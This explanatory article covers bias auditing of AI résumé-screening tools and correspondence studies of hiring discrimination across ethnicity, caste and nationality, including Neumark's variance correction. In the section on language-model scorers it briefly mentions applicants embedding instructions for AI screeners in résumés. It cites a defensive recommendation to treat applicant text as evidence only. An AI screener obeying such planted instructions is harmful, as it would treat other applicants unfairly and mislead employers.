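# Auditing AI hiring tools for bias across cultures

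## How AI screens job applications and how it can be audited

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters job applications before or alongside a human decision. Employers use them mainly because they receive more applications than their staff can read. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internships, and the Indian government received 220.5 million for central government jobs between 2014 and 2022, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). Auditing a tool for bias means checking whether applicants from some groups get worse results than others, and whether their group membership is the reason. A cross-cultural audit compares applicants who differ in ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste or language.

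### From upload to shortlist

Suppose an accountant who trained and worked in Lagos has moved to Manchester and applies for a job there. Her résumé first goes into an applicant tracking system, the database where an employer collects applications and moves them from one stage to the next. Many employers also use a recruiting management system, which advertises jobs, scores applicants and schedules interviews. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and Accenture, describes the two systems together as the foundation of hiring in most organizations.

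The software first parses the résumé, sorting its free-form text into fields for name, address, degrees, employers, dates and skills. Mistakes at this stage affect every later step. For example, a parser that does not recognize a Nigerian accountancy qualification may leave that field empty, so the later steps have no record of the qualification.

Employers can then filter applications by requiring an attribute, such as a bachelor's degree or a license, or excluding one, such as a criminal conviction. Almost half the companies that Fuller and colleagues surveyed screened out any résumé with a gap of more than six months in the work history. If the accountant's move to Manchester took eight months, this filter removes her application without any information about why the gap occurred, and no recruiter sees it even if she meets every other requirement. Employers in the same survey also ranked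 or filtered applicants by work authorization or immigration status.

The tool then compares the remaining applications with the job description and scores or ranks them. A recruiter opens the list, often with the highest scores at the top, reads some of the applications, and decides whom to contact.

### What different tools read

The simplest matching tools look for keywords. If the job description asks for "financial reporting" and the accountant wrote "prepared annual accounts", a strict keyword match misses her experience. Embedding tools get around this by comparing meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool computes one list for the résumé (call it *a*) and one for the job description (*b*) and measures the angle between them:

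cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them data scientists at the staffing company ManpowerGroup in India, describe a typical screening tool in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A language model, meaning an AI system trained on text, first puts the résumé and the job description into a standard structure. An embedding model then converts each into a list of numbers. The similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The tool ranks all applicants by this score and passes on those at the top. An employer can't read an embedding and delete a name or home town, as it could with a list of keywords, because no single number stands for either. If those details are in the text the model receives, they can affect the score.

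A language model can also score applications itself, using the job requirements, screening rules and résumé that the employer gives it. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compare six forms the answer can take: yes or no, a grade on a short scale, a numerical score, a separate assessment of each qualification, a choice between two applicants, and a ranking of several. This decision format is as much a part of the tool's design as the model is. Unlike a keyword match, a language model can recognize that two applicants meet the same requirement even if they describe their experience differently. It also processes everything else on the page, including an applicant's name, membership in a church choir and phrasing. Some applicants now embed instructions to AI screeners in their résumés, so Roy and colleagues recommend that a tool mark the applicant's text as evidence that cannot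 change the rules.

Game-based assessments evaluate applicants on how they play games rather than on their résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how one vendor, pymetrics, built them. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 people already in that role at the client company from the play of random people in its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the usual cutoff between "recommend" and "do not recommend" was 0.5. The model did not use names, but it did depend on the employer's existing staff, whose play defined what a good applicant looked like. Choosing those staff was the main way the employer shaped the model.

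Video and interview tools analyze recorded or live answers, and may use only the words or also the voice and face. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, filed a federal complaint alleging that software from the vendor HireVue favored certain facial expressions, speaking styles and tones of voice. *When AI plays favourites*, from johansen.se, reports that HireVue has since stopped using facial recognition, but that concerns about speech patterns remain. Newer products are conversational. The World Economic Forum article describes an AI interviewer from micro1 that adapts its questions to the applicant's answers and assesses technical and soft skills before any human interview.

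These differences determine what an auditor has to vary. Changing the name on a résumé is a sensible way to test a language-model scorer, but it can't test a tool that uses only gameplay data. For an interview tool, it would make more sense to change the accent or dialect.

### Who makes the decision

Many employers use these products as decision support, where the tool recommends and a person formally decides. But Roy and colleagues point out that a tool can influence which applications get attention, and how applicants are characterized, before a recruiter has read anything. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who has already seen the tool's score is therefore not an independent check on it.

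Jobs in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection at that scale, because nobody could review all the applications by hand. The equivalence is weaker for smaller pools. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work on such pools in which applicants from the bottom half of the ranking still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

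Nobody has a good estimate of how often tools reject people with no human involved. In a 2026 survey by the résumé-building company Resume Genius, 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject applicants with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. In the same survey, 19% said AI screens out some candidates using rules set by humans. In another poll, 65% said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). Part of the difference may come from how people classify filters like the six-month rule, since some managers may consider a rejection under a rule they set to be a human decision, while others report it as automatic.

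### How many employers use screening tools

Articles about AI hiring often state that 90% or more of employers use it, a figure that probably comes from *Hidden Workers* by Fuller and colleagues. *Hidden Workers* reports that more than 90% of the employers surveyed used "their" recruiting management system to filter or rank applicants at the first stage (94% for middle-skill jobs, 92% for high-skill ones). But only 63% of the employers had such a system (75% in the United States, 58% in the United Kingdom and 54% in Germany). The numbers are compatible only if the 90% is a share of the 63%, which would mean that a little under 60% of all the surveyed employers filtered or ranked applicants this way.

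Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to AI use today. Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 senior managers in January and February 2020, excluded companies with fewer than 50 employees, and counted simple filters, such as a degree requirement, as well as more sophisticated tools. Later writers have dropped these qualifications. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms. The World Economic Forum article gives 90% for automated filtering or ranking and adds that about 88% of companies use AI for initial screening, without naming a source for either number. *Hidden Workers* also contains an 88% figure, possibly by coincidence, but it is the share of employers who believed their hiring process was rejecting qualified high-skill candidates.

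More recent first-hand figures are much lower. SHRM, a US-based association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of respondents' organizations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. The results are unweighted, and SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so small differences mean little.

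"Recruiting" also includes tasks other than screening, such as drafting job advertisements and scheduling interviews. SHRM's earlier survey, from February 2025, found that 43% of organizations used AI in human resources, and reported 51% for recruiting and 44% for résumé screening. Those percentages make most sense if each is a share of the one before. If so, about 22% of organizations used AI in recruiting, reasonably close to the later 27%, and only about one in ten used it to screen résumés. These estimates are inferred from SHRM's numbers and could be off by a fair amount. They also understate how often applicants encounter these tools, since the large employers that use AI most are also likely to receive the most applications.

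Less data is available for Europe. In Britain, 31% of organizations used AI or machine learning, according to a 2024 survey by the CIPD, the professional body for human-resources staff, summarized in Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*. Across the European Union, 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), a news report on the EU statistics agency's data. The share using AI to screen applicants must be lower, unless many firms have AI in their recruiting software without knowing it.

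### What "across cultures" covers

Ethnicity, nationality and migration history overlap but are distinct. A British-born accountant with Nigerian parents might share the Lagos applicant's surname but have none of her foreign schooling or work experience. If a tool scores the two women differently, the surname cannot explain the difference. A name, school or volunteer role can indicate religion. In India a surname may also indicate caste, which an auditor working from American racial categories might not think to vary. Roy and colleagues include surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes in their tests, and they cite earlier research arguing that ideas of fairness built on Western categories transfer imperfectly to India.

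Language raises a harder problem because it is sometimes part of the job. An employer may reasonably want an accountant who writes good English, but it has less reason to care which language she spoke at home. A résumé entry that lists Yoruba or Igbo as a native language gives the tool both kinds of information. Yashwant and colleagues vary language and place of residence separately in their test résumés. Before running a test like this, the auditor has to decide which differences the tool may legitimately use.

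Résumé conventions vary by country. Many German applicants still attach a photograph and give their date of birth, while American and British applicants usually leave both out. Fuller and colleagues list foreign qualifications that the host country does not recognize among the barriers to finding work. A filter that requires one exact certificate can exclude an accountant from Lagos even if it does not use her country of origin as a criterion.

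### Three ways to audit a tool

In a behavioral audit, the auditor changes the input and observes the output, which requires no access to the tool's code. For example, the auditor submits the accountant's résumé under a Nigerian name and then under an English one, with everything else the same, and compares the scores. If the scores differ, the cause is either the name or random variation, which the auditor can estimate by submitting identical résumés several times. The result applies only to the configuration tested. Roy and colleagues stress that prompts, rules and decision format all shape what a screener does, so results from a bare language model may not hold for a product that an employer built on it.

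Inspection means examining the code, the model or the training data directly. This can be enough for a keyword filter, because an auditor can read the six-month rule. A language model has billions of numerical weights, and although an auditor can learn what went into its training, they cannot tell from the weights how it will score a particular surname. Inspection also usually requires the vendor's cooperation. Outside researchers have examined seven pymetrics models in a study that pymetrics funded.

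Outcome analysis uses records of real applicants to compare how often each group gets through. Bommasani and colleagues did this with applications that pymetrics had scored, and they note that neither correspondence studies nor audits of a model outside its working environment can observe such outcomes. The records reflect everything that affected the result, including who chose to apply, which makes it hard to identify a cause. If Nigerian applicants pass less often, for example, their names, certificates or work histories might be responsible.

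In a behavioral audit, a synthetic applicant is an invented person whose materials someone wrote or altered for the test. A cue is any detail that suggests group membership, such as a name, a language, a club or a dialect. The gap is the difference between two groups in score, rank or success rate, with rates compared in percentage points. If 12 of every 100 applications with English names succeed and 9 of every 100 with Nigerian names do, the gap is 3 percentage points. A gap in scores needs more interpretation, because a small shift can deny an applicant an interview if her score is near the shortlist cutoff but changes nothing for her if it is far away. Yashwant and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a cue changes an applicant's score and whether it moves her across the cutoff.

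The correspondence study, a method of auditing hiring for bias, is older than AI hiring tools. Economists send matched written applications to real employers and count callbacks, meaning positive first responses such as an invitation to interview. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment with names on American résumés.

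## Matched applications sent to human employers

Records of real applicants rarely show why one group gets fewer callbacks than another, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. In a correspondence study, the researcher invents the applicants and therefore knows everything the employer can read about them.

The inference from such a study goes like this:

1. The applications are equal in everything that matters for the job.
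2. They differ only in the cue, which is usually a name.
3. Employers notice the cue and take it as a sign of group membership.
4. So if one group gets fewer callbacks, employers are treating applicants differently because of the group they seem to belong to.

Researchers can separate the effect of a name from the effect of résumé quality by writing pairs of near-identical applications. They can also build a bank of varied résumés and assign the names at random, as Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) did in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Two applications sent to the same employer may then differ in quality, but each name is as likely to appear on a strong résumé as on a weak one, so the differences cancel out over thousands of applications.

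The second premise is harder to guarantee, since a name can suggest social class as well as ethnicity. The third fails whenever a recruiter skips the name or doesn't recognize its origin. A recruiter who can't tell that a surname is Nigerian can't discriminate on that basis, so including such recruiters moves the measured gap closer to zero.

Only a consistent difference in callback rates across many employers, or across many vacancies at one employer, is evidence of discrimination. If one employer calls Emily and not Lakisha, the recruiter may have filled the last interview slot before opening Lakisha's application.

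### Why researchers switched from actors to paper

In older experiments, researchers recruited real people from two groups as testers, matched them on features such as height, age, dialect and dress, coached them for several days, and sent them to interview for the same jobs. Economists often reserve the term "audit study" for this design. Its main advantage is that researchers can see who gets the job. According to Bertrand and Mullainathan, minority testers in these studies were on average less likely to get a second interview, and less likely to get an offer if they did.

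In the 1990s the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised several objections to studies that sent matched pairs of testers to job interviews. Two people are never identical, and matching them closely makes their remaining differences more important, because the employer has little else to choose between them on. The testers also know what the study is about. In one well-known audit, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects prejudice may unintentionally behave differently in the interview. Testers are also expensive, so most studies used only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could account for the result.

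Written applications avoid these problems. The same résumé can carry either name, nobody has to play the applicant, and an extra application costs very little. But researchers can observe only the employer's first response, and they can study only jobs that accept applications from strangers, not jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

The gap in callbacks between two groups of applicants may overstate or understate the gap in jobs. An applicant who is denied an interview loses a job only if the interview would have led to an offer. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large résumé experiment, cites work by Jarosch and Pilossoph (2019) on discrimination against the long-term unemployed, in which large callback gaps did not lead to equally large differences in finding work. It also cites evidence that the gap between majority and minority applicants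 is larger at the job-offer stage than at the callback stage.

### The Boston and Chicago experiment

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They took real résumés from job-search websites and removed the names and contact details. They then replaced the schools and employers on Chicago résumés with Boston ones, and vice versa. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group and sent most employers two from each, one with a Black-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name.

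The names came from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked first names that were far more common in one group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many respondents did not see that way. This tested the third premise directly, although with members of the public rather than recruiters.

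Of the 2,435 résumés in each group, those with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45% of the time. Résumés with white-sounding names therefore received 50% more callbacks, and this relative difference was almost the same in the two cities. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so the 3.2-point gap between the groups was roughly equal to the effect of eight more years of experience.

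The same data look less dramatic when counted by advertisement. At 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. White applicants got more callbacks than Black applicants at 111 advertisements, and Black applicants got more at 46. Some of the results in both directions must be due to chance, but chance alone would not produce a gap of more than two to one over that many cases.

Better credentials barely raised the callback rate for Black applicants. The rate for white-sounding names rose from 8.5% on the weaker résumés to 10.8% on the stronger ones, while the rate for Black-sounding names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Self-described equal-opportunity employers treated Black applicants no better than other employers did.

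Bertrand and Mullainathan also found evidence against a more innocent explanation. Under this explanation, employers want their interviewees to match the racial mix of the population, and Black job-seekers apply in unusually large numbers, so each faces more competition for a fixed number of places. Black applicants should then have had an advantage in managerial jobs, which few of them seek, but the gap there was the same as elsewhere. Employers with plenty of Black applicants to choose from should also have been more attentive to the quality of their résumés, but they were less attentive.

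### 83,000 applications to 108 companies

The Boston and Chicago experiment could show that employers discriminated on average, but not which ones, because most of them received only four résumés. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large employers, nearly all of them Fortune 500 companies or brands within them. Each employer's jobs were all in different US counties. The researchers planned to send eight applications for each job in four pairs, spread over several days to avoid suspicion, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

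Within 30 days, employers had tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Kline and colleagues estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about a third of a point.

Later papers disagree about this number. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 and describes it as the gap within employers, after adjusting for employer and occupation. The original paper reports 2.1 in both its abstract and its main regression. It reports 1.6 for other quantities, such as the penalty white applicants faced for listing an LGBTQ club, and the estimated racial gap for one baseline applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on his résumé. Adjusting for employer should hardly change the average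 gap, because the design gave each job almost equal numbers of Black and white names.

The comparison with Bertrand and Mullainathan depends on the measure. The gap fell from 3.2 to 2.1 percentage points. In relative terms it fell much further, from 50% to 9%, mainly because the later applicants heard back much more often. Other recent American experiments lie between the two on both measures. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reports a gap of 2.6 points, or 17% of the Black callback rate, in an experiment by Nunley and colleagues, who sent four résumés to each of 2,305 online listings for new college graduates. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large companies may also be less biased than the smaller employers in earlier studies.

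The gap varied a lot between companies. After removing sampling noise, Kline and colleagues estimated that it had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, nearly as large as the average gap. The worst fifth of companies accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a statistical cutoff at which they would expect about one of the 23 to be a mistake. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) later used the same data to grade the companies.

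Industry explained about half the variation in the gaps from company to company, while location explained little. The gaps were large in car sales and servicing and in some kinds of retail. They were much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers, which may mean that a standard hiring process leaves less room for an individual manager's bias.

These applications went through the companies' online portals, so software may have handled some before any person did. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little between the outside vendors that run such portals, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. A tool that disadvantaged Black applicants to the same degree everywhere would not show up in that comparison. Correspondence studies of "human" employers have increasingly become studies of people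 and software together.

### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists usually divide the possible motives for discrimination into two kinds. In taste-based discrimination, an idea developed by Gary Becker, employers would rather not deal with members of a group and will give up some profit to avoid them. Their customers or staff may also have this distaste. In statistical discrimination, employers have no such preference but use group membership to guess at something the résumé leaves out. For example, a recruiter might assume that an accountant from Lagos writes poor English and reject her rather than spend time checking.

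A callback gap can result from an employer's dislike of a group or from a guess about its members. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, note that discrimination on either basis is illegal in the United States and appears to be illegal in the European Union, so a correspondence study can measure unlawful treatment without separating the two. The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy, since better information might correct a wrong guess even though it would not change an employer's dislike.

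One way to separate them is to put the missing information on the résumé. If recruiters reject the accountant because they doubt her English, evidence of fluent English should close most of the gap. Oreopoulos (2011) tried this in Canada in *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?* Employers told him that they treated foreign names, education and experience as signs of possible language problems. But according to Neumark and Rich, the gaps in many cases did not follow the pattern that statistical discrimination predicts when he added information that should have settled the matter. Employers may have come up with their stated reason afterward to justify their decisions, or they may not have believed the résumés.

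Bertrand and Mullainathan found that neither theory fit their results well, because the gap widened as credentials improved. If employers were using race as a proxy for missing skills, stronger credentials should have helped Black applicants more than white ones. If employers simply disliked hiring Black workers, passing over a highly qualified one should have cost them more, so the gap should have narrowed. A variant of the statistical theory, in which employers regard the same credential as a less reliable signal when it comes from a Black applicant, does predict the wider gap. But Bertrand and Mullainathan doubted that it applied to their experiment, because both groups had the same credentials from the same places.

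They also saw no sign that customers' prejudices caused the gap, which was no larger in jobs with more customer contact. But Kline and colleagues, with a far bigger sample, found larger gaps in sectors where jobs involve more social interaction. They also found smaller gaps at more profitable companies, as Becker's theory predicts, though profitable companies differ in many other ways that could affect hiring.

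### Evidence from other countries

Correspondence studies have found ethnic gaps almost everywhere researchers have looked. Keita and colleagues summarize a 2021 review by Quillian and Midtbøen, which covered more than 140 studies in 30 countries and concluded that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021; journal version 2023) pooled 306 experiments with more than 900,000 invented applications. For each experiment, the researchers divided the minority group's callback rate by the majority's. Across the 143 experiments on race and national origin, the pooled ratio was 0.66, meaning the minority callback rate was 34% lower. It was lowest for Arab, Maghrebi and Middle Eastern applicants (0.54), followed by East and Southeast Asian applicants (0.57), Black applicants (0.64),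 and South Asian and Southern European applicants (both 0.70). The ratio for Hispanic and Latin American applicants was 0.87, which was not clearly different from equal treatment until the researchers removed one outlying study.

These figures can't be used to rank how much employers dislike each group, because experiments on Arab and Hispanic applicants took place in different countries and occupations, and results varied widely even within a group. Coverage was also uneven. Of the 306 experiments, on all grounds of discrimination, 196 took place in Europe, 75 in the Americas and 35 elsewhere. Unlike Quillian and Midtbøen, Lippens and colleagues found a significant decline in ethnic discrimination in Europe over time. Neither review had data on the same employers across decades, so changes in which groups and jobs researchers studied might explain part of the difference.

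Individual experiments give a better sense of the size of the gaps. Neumark and Rich obtained the original data from several of them and recalculated the results in the same way:

| Country and year | Applicants with fewer callbacks | Callback rate of comparison group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2011–12 | Turkish | 32.9% | 8.2 |
| Sweden, 2005–06 | Middle Eastern | 26.9% | 9.5 |
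| Malaysia, 2011 | Malay (compared with Chinese) | 22.2% | 15.2 |
| Canada, 2008 | Pakistani | 14.2% | 7.3 |
| Canada, 2008 | Chinese with an English first name | 14.2% | 6.3 |
| Canada, 2008 | Indian | 14.2% | 5.6 |
| Canada, 2008 | Chinese | 14.2% | 5.3 |
| Canada, 2008 | Greek | 14.2% | 3.5 |
| Canada, 2008 | British | 14.2% | 3.1 |
| United States, 2001–02 | Black | 9.7% | 3.0 |

In the Malaysian study, applicants with Malay names received far fewer callbacks than those with Chinese names, even though Malays are the country's largest ethnic group. An auditor who tested only for bias against minorities would have missed this gap.

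The Canadian rows come from Oreopoulos's experiment. He also gave some of his invented applicants foreign degrees or foreign work experience to indicate that they were immigrants. This tests more than names and weakens the first premise, because an employer could reasonably see a foreign degree as less relevant to a Canadian job. Names alone still mattered. An English first name did not help applicants with Chinese surnames, and their gap was, if anything, slightly larger.

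In India, researchers have tested for bias by caste and religion. Thorat and Attewell (2007), in *The Legacy of Social Exclusion*, answered private companies' newspaper advertisements using high-caste Hindu, Dalit and Muslim names. (Dalits belong to the castes once treated as untouchable.) Compared with an equally qualified high-caste applicant, the odds of a positive response were about a third lower for a Dalit name and about two-thirds lower for a Muslim one. Banerjee, Bertrand and colleagues (2009), in *Labor Market Discrimination in Delhi*, sent 3,160 applications to software companies and call centers. They found no discrimination against Muslims in either sector and no caste gap in software. In call centers, applicants from the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes above the Dalits, did significantly worse than upper-caste applicants. Both studies can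 be right because they covered different jobs, so a single figure for caste discrimination in India would not mean much.

Religion is hard to isolate in Europe because a name often suggests both a Muslim background and a foreign origin. Di Stasio and colleagues (2021) studied the treatment of Muslim applicants in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. Keita and colleagues cite the study as evidence of discrimination against applicants from countries with large Muslim populations. Their wording is careful, because a gap for applicants of Pakistani or Turkish origin could reflect their presumed religion, their ethnicity or both. To separate the two, researchers have to vary religion while holding origin fixed.

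### Why equal averages may not be enough

Heckman and Siegelman's most serious objection applies even to a perfect correspondence study, and *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets it out formally. Suppose the résumés are identical except for the name, the name conveys only group membership, and employers believe the two groups are equally good on average in every respect a résumé doesn't show. Even then, employers who don't discriminate in the usual sense could call back one group more than the other.

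The reason is that employers call an applicant back if the quality they can see, plus their guess about the quality they can't see, seems high enough. These guesses may vary more between employers for one group than for the other. For instance, recruiters in Manchester may have a fairly settled idea of what an English accountancy graduate is like but know much less about what to expect from a Nigerian one, so some guess too high and others too low.

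Suppose unseen quality is normally distributed with an average of zero in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. If the researcher sends résumés that fall one unit below the bar, an applicant gets a callback only if the employer puts their unseen quality above 1. That is one standard deviation above average for group A and two-thirds of one for group B, so 15.9% of group A and 25.2% of group B get callbacks. The study finds a 9.3-point gap in favor of group B even though no employer has marked anyone down.

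A stronger résumé reverses the result. If the résumé is one unit above the bar, employers reject the application only when they guess that unseen quality is very low, and such guesses are more common for group B. Group A now gets callbacks 84.1% of the time and group B 74.8%, so the same study shows discrimination against group B even though the employers haven't changed.

Unequal spread can also hide discrimination. Suppose employers mark down every applicant from group B by half a unit. A group B applicant with the weaker résumé is now effectively 1.5 units below the bar, which is one standard deviation for that group, so the group's callback rate for that résumé falls to 15.9%. This matches group A's rate, so the study finds no gap.

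| Résumé sent | Group A | Group B, no penalty | Group B, half-unit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 15.9% | 25.2% | 15.9% |
| One unit above the bar | 84.1% | 74.8% | 63.1% |

To tell the direction of the bias in a real study, a researcher would need to know which group has the wider spread and whether the résumés were above or below the bar. In this simple model, callback rates of 6% to 10%, like those in Boston and Chicago, imply résumés well below it. But Neumark points out that researchers seldom know how their résumés compare with those of real applicants. Researchers also have not agreed on which group has the wider spread. Some early theorists thought it plausible that employers faced more uncertainty about Black workers, while Heckman suggested that the opposite would explain the audit results.

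### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution uses the bottom row of the table as well as the top one. In his model, the probability of a callback for each group is

group A: Φ((βx − c) / σ_A)

group B: Φ((βx + γ − c) / σ_B)

Here *x* is the qualifications on the résumé, β is how much employers value them, *c* is the bar, and each σ is the spread of unseen quality within a group. γ is the effect of belonging to group B, which is negative if employers discriminate against it. Φ converts a distance from the bar, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. If every résumé is equally good, the researcher has only one callback rate per group, and a low rate for group B could come from γ or from σ_B. Varying the quality of the résumés also shows how strongly each group's callbacks respond to better qualifications. That response is weaker when the spread of unseen quality is wider.

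In the last column of the table, group A's callback rates of 15.9% and 84.1% correspond to −1 and +1 standard deviations, so the better résumé moves group A up by 2. Group B's rates of 15.9% and 63.1% correspond to −1 and +0.33, a rise of only 1.33. If employers value the better résumé equally in both groups, group B's spread must be 2 / 1.33 = 1.5 times as large. Multiplying group B's positions by 1.5 converts them to group A's scale, giving −1.5 and +0.5. Both are half a unit below group A's positions, and this difference is the hidden penalty.

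The correction assumes that employers use a bar of this kind and that unseen quality follows a normal distribution or another specified one. Most importantly, it assumes that at least one qualification affects callbacks and is worth the same to employers whichever group the applicant belongs to. A study that varies several qualifications can partly test this last assumption, because a difference in spread should weaken all their effects by the same proportion. Passing the test makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

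Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suit the method because they deliberately used stronger and weaker résumés. The ordinary estimate of the gap, controlling for what was on the résumé, is 3.0 points. Neumark's correction splits the effect of a Black-sounding name into a penalty and an offsetting advantage. The penalty is 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the controls and whether he included men, and the advantage, which comes from a wider spread, is 2.8 to 6.2 points. On this reading, the original experiment understated discrimination.

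However, the corrected figures are much less certain than the original one. The standard error of the penalty is about 4 points, compared with less than 1 point for the simple gap, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant. The key assumption is also most doubtful in this case. Neumark takes the weak response to Black applicants' credentials as evidence of a wider spread, but employers might instead give a Black applicant less credit for the same honors or experience, which would itself be discrimination. The callback data would look much the same under either explanation. In the case Neumark simulated, getting this assumption wrong distorted the size of the penalty but not its direction, which offers some reassurance.

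Neumark and Rich later applied the correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data. The findings of the four housing studies held up. In the six labor-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The Canadian gap for British applicants, which had been hard to explain, now seems spurious. Some of the lost significance probably reflects the method's imprecision, since a real gap can lose significance when the error margin is several times wider. Even so, the results weaken the impression of near-unanimity that the uncorrected studies give and are a good reason to vary résumé quality in any new study.

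How much the objection matters depends on what the study is meant to establish. Neumark wants to know how much lower employers rate members of a group in the real economy. For him, a gap due to unequal spread is an artifact of sending résumés of similar quality, and he knows of no legal writing that treats it as discrimination. Kline and colleagues want to measure disparate treatment, meaning worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, whatever the motive. By that standard, a recruiter who rejects the accountant from Lagos because Nigerian applicants seem harder to predict has still rejected her for being Nigerian. Even if Heckman and Siegelman's objection is right, the name changed the decision, but the size of the gap, or even its direction, may not predict how the same employers would treat applicants with much stronger or weaker résumés.

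## How an application signals cultural background

Correspondence studies rely on cues that indicate an applicant's group without suggesting anything else that could affect the employer's decision, but few cues do this. A recruiter who sees a Yoruba surname on an accountant's résumé may also guess where she was born, whether she needs a visa and how well off her family is. If one of those guesses leads the recruiter not to interview her, the study has correctly measured the effect of her name, but researchers need further evidence to attribute that effect to her ethnicity.

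### How researchers choose names

A list of names can record the background of the people who have each name or the background others assume they have. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) provides the first kind of list for 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames, using voter files from six Southern US states where voters report their own race. But recruiters act on what they believe about an applicant, and voter files can't show whether a recruiter would recognize a name as belonging to a particular group.

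For *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 600 full names. From population records, they picked ten common first names and ten common surnames for each of four racial and ethnic groups. For most names, at least 90% of the people with the name had to belong to the group, but the threshold for Black surnames was 45% because so few American surnames are mostly Black. Combining the first names and surnames within each group gave 400 full names, and pairing English first names with Asian surnames gave another 200. In three surveys in 2021, 4,026 US residents guessed the race, citizenship, income and education of people with these names.

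Among the best-recognized names, respondents took Thomas Wagner for white 93% of the time, Wei Li for Asian 91%, Lakisha Jackson for Black 89% and Julio Perez for Hispanic 87.5%. They correctly identified names from their own group 85% of the time and names from other groups 71%, so the strength of a cue also depends on the reader.

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 correspondence studies that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names, and more than a third had reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular book. In his own survey of 7,881 people, respondents identified typically Black first names as Black 82.5% of the time when he paired them with a typically Black surname, but 66.5% when he paired them with a typically white one.

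Darolia and colleagues surprisingly found no racial discrimination in an experiment that used the first names Chloe and Ryan with the surnames Washington and Jefferson to signal that applicants were Black. Gaddis found that people take someone with a white first name and a typically Black surname to be white 68% of the time. Many employers in the experiment may therefore not have realized that an applicant was meant to be Black, although the experiment also differed from others in ways that might explain its result.

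### What else a name conveys

In New York birth records, about 92% of the children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis found that respondents recognized names as Black 92% of the time when the least educated Black mothers favored them, and 60% of the time when the most educated did. An auditor who wants a strong racial cue will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer background.

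People also use class to guess race. In *What Race Is Lacey?*, Barlow and Lahey (2018) found that student raters were four times as likely to call a "white" name Black if they thought the mother was uneducated rather than highly educated.

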